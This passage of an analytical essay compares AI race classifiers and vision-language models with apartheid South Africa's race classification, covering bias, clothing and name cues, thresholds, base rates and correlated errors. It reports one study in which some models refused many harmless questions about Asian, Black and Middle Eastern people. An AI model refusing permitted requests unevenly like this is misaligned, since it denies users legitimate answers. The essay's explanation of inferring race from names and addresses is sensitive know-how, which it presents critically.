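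Other models err in the opposite direction. Cui, Berg and Amodio, in *Racial Bias in Facial Recognition*, trained networks on UTKFace, where White faces predominate, and on the more balanced FairFace. They then looked for the point in a series of blended faces at which a network was equally likely to classify a face as Black or White. The networks trained on UTKFace classified faces as White until they were about 70–80% Black, while those trained on the more balanced data switched near 50%. Across different subsets of the data, the switching point ranged from 30% to 93%. Berg (2021), in *Racial Bias in Automated Face Classification Models*, a conference abstract from the same project, described the errors of networks trained mostly on White faces as "hypodescent-like". That seems to be the opposite of the later result, and neither paper explains the difference.

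In the project's last experiment, the researchers trained one network on labels from annotators who strongly favoured White people and another on labels from those who did not. The main analysis used labels from 953 White Americans, who also rated how warmly they felt towards several racial groups. The network trained on the more prejudiced annotators' labels classified faces as Black at a lower share of Black features. It was also less accurate on Black faces (73% against 85%), while the differences for the other groups were not statistically significant.

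This matches the South African record more closely than a general lean towards the less privileged group would. The officials Posel describes each had their own idea of what a Coloured person looked like, and in this experiment annotators' attitudes moved the border between racial groups, and a network then reproduced the shift. Duke Today's *How People Perceive Multiracial Faces Isn't Always So Black and White* (2023) reports research led by the psychologist Analia Albuja, which also found that hypodescent depends on who is looking.

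### Self-identified race and mixed-race people

*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* also tested the FairFace classifier against self-identified race, using the Chicago Face Database. When the categories were White, Black, Asian and "Others", the classifier matched about 90% of the labels. It did substantially worse on Latino and Indian faces when those were separate categories. The pictures are easy to classify because they have plain backgrounds and people facing the camera, so 90% is probably near the upper end of what this classifier would achieve against self-identified race.

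Mixed-race people are mostly missing from this research because the usual lists of races have no category for them. Faces made by digitally averaging two strangers are a weak substitute, because real children of mixed parentage do not look like averages. A multiracial expansion of the database, described in *Chicago Face Database*, contains portraits of real people and would support a better test. It includes ratings by human observers, who tended to see the faces they perceived as more Black as angrier and more threatening.

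Adding a category may not be enough. Wolfe and colleagues also gave CLIP captions with the words "multiracial", "biracial" and "mixed race". These captions matched less well as the share of Black features fell, much as "Black" did. If CLIP had recognised a mixture, they should have matched best at the midpoint between Black and White.

There seems to be no published test of how race classifiers label South Africans once classed as Coloured, and this is the most obvious gap in the evidence for a comparison with apartheid. Many of them have ancestors from Africa, Europe and Asia, and neither FairFace nor the Chicago Face Database has a category for them. A seven-category model would have to assign them to one of its existing categories. The results for Latino and Southeast Asian faces suggest that different models would assign them to different categories, but that is a guess based on other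 groups.

The nearest usable data may be in *UFPR-PEs*, where Brazilian politicians declared their own race using the national census categories, including *parda*. About 45% of Brazilians chose this category in 2022. The paper leaves the word untranslated because "mixed-race" implies something about ancestry that the Brazilian term does not. The researchers used the dataset's videos of 5,103 politicians to test face recognition, not race labels, but someone could run race classifiers on the same videos to see how they label the people who call themselves *parda*.

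### Would any set of boxes do the same?

The alternative explanation is that any classification procedure errs most often near the borders between its categories. If so, the models would make the same errors even if apartheid had never existed.

The paper by Atabuzzaman and Thomas contains good evidence that models make more errors when categories are close together, even if no government has defined those categories for political ends. In a test unrelated to race, they asked models to identify a dog's breed from four options. LaViDa-LLaDA was right every time when the wrong options were very different breeds, but less than half the time when they were similar breeds and the answers were of equal length.

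The number of categories also affects the error rate, which partly explains the high accuracy that Sony and colleagues reached with only four. Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond black and white*, propose continuous ethnicity labels for face recognition data in place of separate categories. Continuous labels have no boundary at which a person can be misclassified, although anyone who later needs a yes-or-no answer will have to set one.

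Gradual variation does not explain every error. *Are multiracial faces perceptually distinct?* (2025) reports five studies in which people's mental representations of multiracial faces were distinct from those of Latino faces and of faces from a single racial group. It concludes that people probably misclassify multiracial faces at a later stage than perception. If so, observers can see that a face fits none of the usual categories but still have to pick one. The limited choice of categories would then cause the error, and a better view of the face would not prevent it. The same would be true of any form with too few options, including apartheid's population register.

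Four of the five predictions follow simply from having borders between groups. People near a border will get different answers from different judges, their relatives may fall on the other side of it, and a small change in appearance can carry them across. The fifth prediction, about the direction of the errors, needs another explanation because a border by itself doesn't favour either side. If models consistently moved borderline people into less privileged groups, the South African record would have predicted something that borders alone do not. CLIP did this for women, but the networks trained on UTKFace did the reverse. A particular model's training pictures and annotators are a better guide to which way it will lean than the history of apartheid.

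## Do models also judge by clothing, company and language?

A South African official could treat a waiter's uniform, a spouse or a way of speaking as evidence of race. A race classifier given a tightly cropped face has almost none of this information. A vision-language model given a whole photograph can also use clothes and surroundings, and a language model can infer race from a name or a few sentences.

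If clothing changes the race people see in a face, a model can learn the same bias from the labels and descriptions in its training data.

### Clothes and ambiguous faces

*Looking the Part* (Freeman, Penner and colleagues, 2011) tested whether clothing affects how people judge race from faces. It used 16 computer-generated faces, each in 13 versions that ran from White to Black, and varied which faces wore business clothes and which wore a janitor's clothes. The researchers asked 34 undergraduates to label each face White or Black as quickly and accurately as possible. The students were more likely to label a face Black when it wore a janitor's clothes than when it wore business clothes.

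The effect was small. The coefficients from this experiment and a repeat with 21 students imply that the clothes shifted the share of "Black" answers by roughly three to six percentage points for the most ambiguous faces. The repeat also recorded the students' mouse movements. When they chose "White" for a face in janitor's clothes, the cursor tended to bend towards "Black" on the way.

Clothing mattered more the more ambiguous the face was. This is what one would expect of any judge, human or machine, that adds the evidence from clothes to the evidence from the face. With only two categories, the softmax formula becomes:

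$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(f + c)}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the answer "Black", $f$ is how strongly the face points to that answer, and $c$ is how strongly the clothes do. Suppose a janitor's uniform adds 0.5. If the face points neither way ($f = 0$), the probability rises from 50% to 62%. If the face points clearly to "Black" ($f = 4$), it rises only from 98.2% to 98.9%.

Freeman and colleagues propose more specifically that a uniform brings to mind low status, which in turn brings to mind the category Black. They built a small simulated network that worked this way, and its answers closely matched the students'. But they set the strengths of its connections partly from earlier studies and their intuition, so the match shows only that stereotypes could have produced the results. They also accept that the students may have responded to something other than status, such as stereotypes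 about intelligence or "dirty work".

Hair can have a similar effect. *Racial Fluidity and Inequality in the United States* (Saperstein and Penner, 2012) describes an experiment by MacLin and Malpass in which people saw an ambiguous face with either a stereotypically Latino or a stereotypically Black hairstyle. The hairstyle changed the race they assigned, and they judged the same face to have darker skin when the hair was "Black".

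### Does losing a job change the race others see?

Outside the laboratory, the best-known evidence comes from a long-running US survey of 12,686 people, whose interviewers recorded each person's race as white, black or other. Penner and Saperstein (2008), in *How Social Status Shapes Race*, reported that interviewers were more likely to see unemployed, poor or imprisoned people as black, and less likely to see them as white, whatever race interviewers had recorded for them before. The perceived race of 20% of the people surveyed changed at least once in 19 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Racial stereotypes and social status*. Among people previously seen as white, 10% of those who went to prison received a different label, compared with 4% of the others, according to figures quoted in Mother Jones' *race and status* (2008). Saperstein and Penner later reported that people who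 married were more likely to be seen as white.

Careless recording could also explain the changes in recorded race. National Geographic's *Social status shapes racial identity* (2008) notes that the same survey got people's gender wrong only 0.27% of the time, so such mistakes probably account for few of the changes. But even a few random errors can make status appear to affect race, as the sociologist Aaron Gullickson shows in *Racial Fluidity, Social Status, and Measurement Error*.

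He simulated a population of 9,000 people in an advantaged group, 10% of them unemployed, and 1,000 in a disadvantaged group, 20% of them unemployed. Nobody changes group, but each of two surveys records the wrong group for 1% of people. About 100 people seem to move from the disadvantaged group to the advantaged one. Roughly 90 of them were advantaged people misrecorded in the first survey, so only about 11% of the apparent movers are unemployed, compared with 20% of those who stay in the disadvantaged group. The recording errors make it look as if having a job turned people into members of the advantaged group.

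Kramer, DeFina and Hannon made this objection in 2016, using a simulation of how people reported their own race. Saperstein and Penner (2016), in *Still Searching for a True Race?*, answered that the critics had added errors to only one of the two reports being compared. Adding errors to both reproduced only part of the effect. In the real data, unemployment more than doubled the odds that someone would identify as black, while random errors raised them by about 45%.

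The reply is much less convincing about the labels that interviewers assigned, which matter more for a comparison with officials. In its own results, unemployment raised the odds of a "black" label by about 38% in the real data and by about 39% in simulations where labels changed only at random. For "white" labels, the real effect of unemployment was slightly larger than chance would usually produce. Saperstein and Penner also removed isolated changes, where one label differed from the two before it and the two after, and got similar estimates. But this wouldn't remove any errors that occurred in other patterns.

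A better test compares each person only with themselves at other times. In Gullickson's simulation, this removed the bias. *Can Incarceration Really Strip People of Racial Privilege?* (Hannon and DeFina 2016) made such comparisons and found that interviewers were no more likely to see people as black when interviewing them in prison. The share of "white" labels fell in prison for 61 people and rose for another 61. Saperstein and Penner responded that other analyses and datasets had shown them that changes in a person's status affected how that person was classified, and named the clothing experiment as their strongest causal evidence.

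Another group of critics, Alba and colleagues, found that most of the changes involved Hispanic and mixed-race people, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Former Visiting Scholars Saperstein and Alba in American Journal of Sociology*. Non-Hispanic white and black people rarely changed category. This fits the experiment, where clothes had little influence on the classification of faces that clearly resembled one type. Overall, the evidence supports a small effect of status on how observers label borderline people. The 20% figure includes changes from every cause, so it doesn't measure that effect.

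### Changing the clothes and keeping the face

To test whether a model also uses clothing to judge race, a researcher could show it the same face in different clothes and ask for the person's race each time. No published experiment seems to have done exactly this. Several recent ones are similar but measure something else.

*GeoBiaset* (2026) inserted artificial people into photographs and had models guess where each picture was taken. One model, GeoCLIP, was 15.5% less accurate at naming the continent when a Black person wore clothes that the researchers associated with Black people than when the person wore standard clothing. Accuracy fell by 10.6% for East Asian people and 9.0% for Southeast Asian people but did not fall for Middle Eastern people. GeoCLIP therefore associated clothing with parts of the world, and a model could also use that association to guess race. But the result doesn't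 show that clothes would change a race label when the face is visible.

*StylisticBias* (2026) comes closest to the right design. It generated 500 faces and made 50 versions of each, changing one detail at a time, such as clothing or grooming. It then put 25 yes-or-no questions about social judgements to six models and found that a few visual details caused most of the bias. The models were more alike in which details affected their answers than in how strongly, and the effects were weaker in larger models. The study did not measure race labels, but researchers could reuse its pictures to do so.

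*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) took the opposite approach, using an image editor to change the apparent race or gender of people in real photographs while keeping their clothes, pose and background the same. The editor could also alter the hairstyle if the new face required it, so the study did not fully separate hair from face.

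Hair is hard to exclude even from programs meant to examine only faces. In *A Facial Feature Discovery Framework for Race Classification Using Deep Learning* (2021), Khan, Ali and colleagues divided pictures into seven kinds of region, including hair, background, nose, eyes and mouth, and chose five that helped their program classify race.

Researchers can also blame the wrong cue for a model's errors. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) examined IBM's Watson classifier, which labelled gender rather than race. Of the 33 darker-skinned women it labelled as men, 29 had short hair, which seemed to explain the errors. But other classifiers still differed in accuracy between groups when tested on faces cropped to remove the hair.

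Atabuzzaman and Thomas's comparison of crops can't separate the effects of individual cues either, because the looser crop added hair, clothes and background at once. The simplest next step would be to give models the pictures from Freeman and colleagues' experiment. There are only 416 of them (16 faces, each in 13 versions and two outfits), and the students' answers are available for comparison.

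### Names, profiles and posts

Models that read text can use many more of the signs that officials relied on. In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 information in stages about 263 US users of the social network X. The model had to classify each user as White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or Other, or answer "unknown".

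| Information given to the model | Race labels that matched |
|---|---|
| Username and display name | 69% |
| The above and the profile text | 72% |
| The above and one post | 77% |
| The above and two more posts | 80% |
| The above and the profile picture | 85% |

White users were the largest group, so a program that always answered "White" would have scored 34%. Names alone accounted for most of the model's improvement from that baseline to its best result. The picture added only five points because it was added last, after the posts. In a separate run, the model scored 84% from names, profile text and pictures without any posts, 12 points more than from names and profile text alone. The posts added almost nothing once the model had the picture, because much of what they revealed about race was also visible in the photograph.

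The last step used the older GPT-4o because the researchers could not send pictures to GPT-5 through its API. The change of model could therefore explain some of the final gain.

The 85% figure measures the model's agreement with human annotators, who looked mainly at selfies but also used cultural references and what users wrote about themselves. The model and the annotators were therefore judging partly by the same signs. The researchers also dropped anyone whose race seemed unclear, so the figure doesn't cover borderline cases. Some profile text required little inference because it stated an ethnicity, as in "Latina mom". The model had to infer more from a word like "finna", which is common in African American English.

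Yang and colleagues told the model to analyse "Language style, grammar, and vocabulary choices", along with a user's interests and tone. These instructions resemble South Africa's 1967 clause on "habits, education and speech". The researchers told the model to treat speech as evidence of race, but it had learned from its training text which expressions go with which groups.

### A name and a place

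Researchers who need to estimate the race of voters usually have no photographs. The standard method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which combines how common a surname is in each racial group with where each group lives:

$$P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname, place}) \propto P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname}) \times P(\text{place} \mid \text{race})$$

Suppose that half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White. One of them lives in a wealthy district that is home to one in every 10,000 Black Americans and nine in every 10,000 White Americans. Because the surname is evenly split, the person's probability of being Black is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. For someone with the same surname in a district with the opposite figures, it would be 90%. The label depends on the address, much as it could when a South African official asked which neighbourhood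 a family lived in.

Language models can infer race from names and locations without census tables. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, gave models the full names and counties of 10,000 Florida voters, divided equally among four racial groups. The voters had stated their race when they registered. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash matched the stated race of 83.8% of them, compared with 78.0% for a version of BISG that also uses first and middle names. Without the county, Gemini still matched 82.8%. Newer or more elaborate models were not always more accurate. GPT-5.4 mini, set to reason at length, classified 91% of a balanced sample as White and was right about only 33% of the sample.

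On a set of US elected officials, Gemini scored 90.4% from names and places, slightly better than the 88.8% that a method combining names with photographs of their faces had scored. The first version of Dasanaike's study, *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026), shows that Gemini scored 81.4% without the officials' cities. Adding the city therefore raised the score by nine points, whereas adding the county had raised it by just one for Florida voters. One possible reason is that a name and a city are enough to identify some officials, who may appear in the model's training text.

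Given these results, faces matter less than a comparison with apartheid might suggest. A government or company that wanted race labels could often get them from names and addresses about as accurately as from photographs.

### When poverty or a job affects the label

Like the officials, models use signs that are associated with race because of how people have lived, including where law or prejudice forced them to live. But for the officials, some of these signs also bore directly on general acceptance, because employers and neighbours were among the people whose opinion counted. A janitor's uniform can only change how likely a model's guess is to match the label.

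A clue that improves guesses on average will still mislead about people whose circumstances are unusual for their group. In the first version of Dasanaike's paper, BISG failed to recognise about 40% of Black voters in the poorest areas of North Carolina and over 65% in the richest, while Gemini showed no clear trend with neighbourhood wealth. The later version makes a more cautious claim, that language models nearly halved the link between neighbourhood wealth and mistaken "White" labels for Black voters in three states, but did not reduce it for Hispanic voters.

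Such errors can distort any study of inequality that relies on the labels. Suppose 50 Black employees earn $20,000 and another 50 earn $60,000, so the average is $40,000. If a model labels 20 of the higher earners White because they wear suits in their photographs, an auditor using those labels would calculate the average Black employee's pay as $35,000.

Wrong labels can also make gaps between groups look smaller than they are, because they mix the groups together. Dasanaike found that BISG did this to racial gaps in voter turnout and neighbourhood income. An auditor who knows only that a classifier is 85% accurate therefore can't tell whether it will exaggerate a gap or hide one.

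The safest precaution is to keep whatever is being studied out of the information used to guess race. Someone auditing pay should crop out suits and leave out job titles, even if this makes the guesses somewhat less accurate. Dasanaike gives a similar warning about party registration. Including it raised Gemini's accuracy from 84.7% to 86.7% in a sample of 300 voters, or six more correct labels, but anyone who used those labels to study how race affects voting would partly be measuring the model's assumptions about which party Black and White people support.

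## Where does the comparison fail because a model is statistical?

A race classifier is a fixed calculation that its owner can copy, test and run on millions of faces. South African officials did not work that way, so a model can rely on the same signs of race as an official and still make different errors. Some of the differences between them are advantages of the model, while others make its errors harder to escape.

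### One picture, one label

The numbers inside a trained classifier don't change between uses, so it gives the same picture the same label every time. South African officials were less consistent, and Posel found that nobody reviewed their reasoning unless the person they had classified appealed, which few did. With a classifier, a person's label doesn't depend on how strict or tired an official is.

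A model classifies each photograph separately, so the label it gives a person can change with the light or the crop. LLaVA-1.5's label changed for many Latino faces when the image showed more than the face. A general model's answer can also depend on how the question is worded. Atabuzzaman and Thomas asked LaViDa-LLaDA to pick the right description of a bird from four options. It was right 97.7% of the time when the correct option was longer than the others, and 6.4% of the time when it was shorter. South African officials are unlikely to have chosen a race by the length of its name. A bias toward long answers can't explain the model's errors on race, though, since the model gave the long labels "Latino Hispanic" and "Southeast Asian" to only about 1% or fewer of the tightly cropped faces that should have had them.

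Models that write their answers can also give different answers to the same picture and question, because they often draw each word at random, using the softmax percentages as the odds. If a face scores 35% for White, 28% for Black, 26% for Indian and 12% for Asian, a program that always reports the highest score would answer "White" every time. A model that draws at random would answer "White" in about a third of its runs, and two runs would match only 28% of the time. For a face that scores 99% for one category, two runs would match about 98% of the time. The randomness matters mostly for borderline cases, and developers can avoid it by having the model always choose the most likely answer.

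A model can also be inconsistent in whether it answers at all. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) asked image models from OpenAI and Google to alter artificial faces so that they looked, for example, Hispanic and gay. They sent each request up to five times. OpenAI's model sometimes refused a request and then complied when it was repeated, while Google's rarely refused and was more consistent. Because the models were altering faces rather than labelling them, the result doesn't show how stable race labels are.

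A model's consistency is a disadvantage for people it misclassifies. A South African whom one official had classified as Native could hope that another would decide differently, but a fixed classifier gives the same wrong label to everyone who runs it on the same picture. A company therefore can't check a label by running the program again.

### Testing a model and testing an official

South Africa kept no central record of how officials made their decisions, so nobody can now work out how often two officials would have agreed about the same person. A model's owner, by contrast, can test it on thousands of labelled faces in an afternoon and see how often it matches the labels and which groups it gets wrong.

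For example, *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested three candidate programs for reading the race of people in AI-generated pictures. The test used 1,832 faces from pictures in which an image generator had been asked to draw groups of people of a single race and gender. The FairFace classifier and CLIP matched the requested race for 95–96% of the faces, and DeepFace for 88%.

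These figures are far above the two-in-three accuracy of the best models on FairFace's own photographs. The artificial faces came from fewer racial groups, and image generators tend to produce typical members of a group. The test suited a study of generated pictures, but it would be a poor guide to how the same programs perform on people in the street.

The labels used to test a classifier can also be inconsistent. *Preliminary Studies on a Large Face Database* (2018) found 33 people in the MORPH-II dataset, with 132 pictures in all, whose recorded race varied between photographs. The researchers gave each person the label that most of their pictures carried. Where no label had a clear majority, they judged the face themselves, after reading about race perception and practising on pictures with correct labels. They labelled anyone whose race was still unclear "Other". A classifier that disagreed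 with one of these labels might be no less accurate than the researchers.

If the South African government had sent the same hundred people to two offices in 1955, even that imperfect test would have shown how much the result depended on the official. Researchers can run the equivalent test on any model they have access to, as Khan and Fu did with four networks. The ability to run such tests counts in favour of models, provided that someone runs them before anyone relies on the labels.

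### Leaving a person unclassified

A classifier with a minimum score, or threshold, of 80% would not label the face that scored 35% for White. The Population Registration Act did not let officials leave a person unclassified. The Spectator's *The Dirtiest Job in the World* describes Thomas Beecher, who was left in a paper bag in a church when he was a few hours old. Nobody knew who his parents were. A British couple fostered him, but by the age of one he looked slightly sallow, and welfare officials decided that he should be Coloured. One of them told a reporter, "I've seen the child and I know he is Coloured".

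The closest equivalent to abstention in South Africa was delay, which could be worse than a decision. Bowker and Star cite a 1984 Associated Press report that the authorities detained two preschool children for three years while deciding their race. They also quote Horrell's account of Black people who waited for hours outside a registration office in the early years of apartheid. An official told them to come back the following week, but they refused because they had already waited the day before, were losing pay, and feared arrest if they remained unclassified.

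Abstention therefore helps only if the person loses nothing by it. If a company requires a race label to open an account, for instance, someone the system leaves unlabelled can't open one. The company could pass doubtful cases to a human, but that human would then be deciding people's race by looking at them, as the South African official did.

A threshold can also make a classifier look better than it is. Suppose a classifier labels 800 typical faces with 95% accuracy and 200 borderline faces with 50% accuracy, for an overall accuracy of 86%. If a threshold removes all the borderline faces and no others, the developer can advertise 95% accuracy, although the classifier no longer labels a fifth of the people. A real threshold would not catch every borderline face, because softmax can give a high percentage to a face that fits no category.

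General models abstain differently, by declining to answer. In *VISTA*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) showed six models pictures of White, Black, Asian, Hispanic and Middle Eastern people and asked questions such as what positive qualities they saw in the person. Four models almost always answered, but Qwen2-VL refused 51% of the questions about Asian people and 35% of those about Black people. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 65% of the questions about Asian people and 49% of those about Middle Eastern people. The gaps persisted when the researchers used real photographs from FairFace instead of artificial pictures.

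Many of these refusals came with safety disclaimers, so they probably had little to do with uncertainty about anyone's race. The disclaimers suggest that training had made the models avoid sensitive subjects, but unevenly. Liao and colleagues point out that refusals are harder to spot than offensive answers, because an auditor notices the pattern only after asking about many people from each group. A threshold on a dedicated race classifier is easier to check, since the developer can count how many people in each group fall below it.

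### Looking for a small group in a large city

A detector that is right about almost everyone can still be wrong about most of the people it picks out. This happens when a police force, for example, uses it to search a large population for a small group.

Suppose a minority makes up 1% of a city's one million inhabitants. A detector flags 95% of the minority's members (its sensitivity) and 5% of everyone else (its false-positive rate).

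| | Members of the minority | Everyone else | Total | Members' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inhabitants | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 | 1% |
| Flagged, with 5% false positives | 9,500 | 49,500 | 59,000 | 16% |
| Flagged, with 0.5% false positives | 9,500 | 4,950 | 14,450 | 66% |

With 5% false positives, about five in six of the people flagged are not members. The general formula is:

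$$\text{share} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f(1-b)}$$

Here $s$ is the sensitivity, $f$ is the false-positive rate, and $b$ is the base rate, the minority's share of the population. If the minority made up 30% of the city, 89% of the people flagged would be members. On a test set with equal numbers of members and non-members, the figure would be 95%. A supplier could therefore honestly report 95%, but a buyer who expected the same result in the city would be badly misled.

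Cutting false positives to 0.5% helps a great deal, but the usual way to do it is to raise the threshold, which also makes the model miss more members. If sensitivity fell to 70%, members would make up 59% of the people flagged instead of 66%, and 3,000 members would go unflagged.

The same arithmetic would apply to a human observer with the same error rates. But South African officials sorted a whole population into a few large groups and rarely had to pick out a tiny one from a crowd. Their record mostly concerns people on the edges of a category, so it offers little evidence that a search for a rare group can flag more people outside the group than in it.

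Checking everyone twice would solve much of the problem if the errors were random. A second, independent check of the 59,000 flagged people would flag 95% of the 9,500 members again but only 5% of the 49,500 others, leaving 11,500 people, of whom 78% would be members. But if the detector flagged the others because of how they look, a second check with the same detector would flag most of them again. Khan and Fu found that conflicting labels cluster on particular people, which suggests that errors would too.

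### When every judge makes the same mistake

The same problem arises when several models judge one person. Suppose three judges choose between two categories, each is wrong 20% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or when all three do:

$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

Suppose three judges are each wrong about 20% of people, and their errors are independent. A majority vote cuts the error rate to 10.4%, and all three judges are wrong about only 0.8% of people. Three copies of one model with the same 20% error rate always give the same answer to the same picture, so their majority is still wrong 20% of the time, and all three copies are wrong about the same people.

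In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. They show mathematically that the group's decisions can get worse when everyone adopts one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what any one of them would use alone.

Models from different companies can fail the same people too. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) uses records from commercial systems by Google, Microsoft and Face++ that name the emotion on a face. The table compares how often all three systems were wrong about the same picture with the rate expected if their errors were independent, which is the product of the three error rates.

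| Dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFDB | 28%, 34%, 39% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| AFNET | 28%, 32%, 36% | 3.2% | 17.8% |
| EXPW | 27%, 35%, 38% | 3.6% | 18.1% |
| FER+ | 16%, 32%, 32% | 1.6% | 6.6% |

All three systems failed on the same picture four to six times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. Some pictures were hard, and the systems failed together more often on pictures that human annotators disagreed about. But they also failed together on some pictures that nearly all the annotators agreed on.

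Better models did not help the affected people much. In tests that covered speech and text as well as faces, when one system improved, only 10% of the items it newly got right were ones that the other two systems had got wrong, although these made up 27% of the items it could have improved on. In one year, one of Amazon's text systems corrected 78 items that all three systems had got wrong, but its new errors created another 78 such items.

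Shared training data is one reason different systems fail the same people. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) divided the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if errors were independent, and found that training systems on the same data reliably raised this ratio. Building them on the same general model had mixed effects. Systems failed the same people more often when developers trained only a small classifier on top of the general model than when they also adjusted the model itself. Sony and colleagues used the first method for their race classifiers, so several companies that did the same with one general model might well mislabel the same people.

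Research on language models suggests that shared errors may become more common as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models and found that the more accurate ones had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. On one set of questions with four options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. The paper also simulated 20 employers who each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had picked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.3%, though some of the difference may reflect justified agreement about who was unsuitable.

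Having models vote does little good when their errors are this similar. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting did not reliably select the correct answer. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 4,928 mixed teams of models on estimation problems. None did significantly better than the best team that used repeated answers from a single model.

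None of these studies tested race labels, and the evidence on whether models agree about race is mixed. In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering*, FairFace, CLIP and DeepFace agreed closely on the artificial faces, with a kappa of at least 0.85 for every pair. On photographs, Khan and Fu's four networks agreed fairly well about faces labelled Black (0.78) and less about those labelled South Asian (0.65) or White (0.62). Among people labelled White, they were most likely to agree about those with blond hair. A second model may therefore repeat the first one's answer on typical faces, but different models disagree often enough on borderline faces to make a second model worth using, unless both learned from the same labels.

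People share errors too. Toups and colleagues compared two dermatologists with two models on 656 pictures of skin lesions and found that the dermatologists' results were even more alike than the models'. But the models' failures overlapped most on the darkest skin, and the dermatologists' did not. By contrast, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that models' errors in forecasting were more alike than people's. The errors of three leading language models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters.

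The comparison with apartheid understates the problem of models repeating the same errors. South African officials' errors weren't independent either, because they had many prejudices in common. But the officials worked with different criteria, and the judges who heard appeals overruled the boards in most of the reported cases. If an employer, a bank and a government office all bought the same race classifier, a person could go to all three without getting a second opinion.

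### Reasons, leniency and speed

A South African official or court could give a reason for a decision. SAHA's *In the firing line* reproduces part of the cross-examination of Oscar Henry Felton, whom the state accused of passing for White. The state's lawyer asked Felton for his mother's maiden and Christian names. He thought of himself as White, but the court classified him as Coloured because his mother was. However unjust the rule, Felton knew which fact had decided the case, and he could have contested it by showing that officials had misclassified his mother.

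A race classifier gives a label and perhaps a percentage, without reasons, so someone who wants to dispute "Latino, 62%" has no stated fact to deny. A vision-language model will write an explanation if asked, but the explanation may not describe the calculation that produced the label. A better way to find out what affected the label is to change one part of the picture at a time and see whether the label changes. This requires access to the model and some skill, which the person in the photograph may not have.

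The officials' advantage was limited in practice because, as SAHA notes, the Population Registration Office held its inquiries in confidence and most people never reached a court.

Officials could also be lenient, as the staff of Watson's buffer school often were. A classifier has no such discretion, and its owner can program exceptions only for situations that someone has foreseen.

The same freedom allowed officials to be intrusive or vindictive. Bowker and Star retell a newspaper story about Johannes Botha, a mail carrier in Durban. In 1960, two investigators pushed past his wife into the living room, demanded the family's documents and asked whether her husband was white. They also questioned the neighbours and the couple's four-year-old son about a Coloured man who had visited the house on two Sundays. The neighbours had taken him for a relative, but Botha had been interested in buying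 a used car from him. Other people reported acquaintances out of spite. A model's classification of a face doesn't depend on grudges or gossip, so losing the officials' discretion also has a benefit.

The difference in speed is easier to judge. The officials took twelve minutes a case, so classifying a million people would have taken 200,000 hours, or a year's work for about 100 officials. A program that took a full second per picture would finish in under twelve days on one computer. One official would have needed about 20,000 years to label the nearly 200 million pictures that Girrbach and colleagues labelled with a classifier.

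Many South Africans still had no identity card twelve years after the Act, and this delay protected some of them for a while. A state with a race classifier and a collection of photographs would not face that delay, and it could classify everyone again whenever it changed the categories. It could also do this without summoning anyone. South Africans knew that the state had classified them because they had to attend an interview, fill in a form or carry a card, but a person labelled by a camera may never find out and so can't object.

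### The categories themselves

Critics who compare race classifiers with apartheid can reply that all these differences concern how errors arise and spread, and that none affects the choice of categories. A model trained on the Act's three main categories could be perfectly consistent, withhold doubtful answers and explain the rest, but every label it gave would still be White, Coloured or Native. If a person would have chosen a different category, a threshold could only leave that person unlabelled.

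The reply is correct, and it applies even to the arithmetic. The figure of 16% in the city example depends on an agreed definition of who belongs to the minority. Suppose that 5,000 of the people flagged by mistake each have one grandparent from the group. If one such grandparent is enough for membership, 14,500 of the 59,000 people flagged are members, and the share rises from 16% to 25% with no change to the model. More test pictures would not show which definition is right. Someone has to choose one before anyone can count the errors, and in South Africa Parliament made that choice.

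## Does the record predict how race labels from faces are used?

In South Africa, recording people's race in a central register did harm only because other laws attached consequences to race, and the officials who applied those laws got that information from the register.

### The laws that used a person's race

The TRC, South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, listed the main apartheid laws in its final report. Several arrived within months of one another. In May 1950 Parliament extended a ban on sex between white people and Africans to cover Coloured people and Asians. The Population Registration Act and the Group Areas Act both took effect on 7 July. Under the Group Areas Act, the government could reserve an area for one racial group, and people had to live in an area reserved for their own. Two laws of 1951 removed Coloured voters from the common voters' roll and barred Black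 workers from skilled building jobs in white urban areas. (The courts struck down the voting law, but the government revived it in 1956 after enlarging the Senate and the appeal court.)

Other laws covered marriage, movement and schooling. A 1949 law banned marriage between white people and anyone else. From 1952 Africans had to carry a reference book, or pass, which police checked to see whether the holder had permission to be in a town. From 1953 the government ran a separate and much poorer school system for Africans.

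Most people who applied these laws could read a person's race on a card, so they did not have to judge it themselves. One official's decision could therefore disrupt both a marriage and an education, as it did for the Cape Town family in Horrell's account.

### The "Book of Life" and IBM

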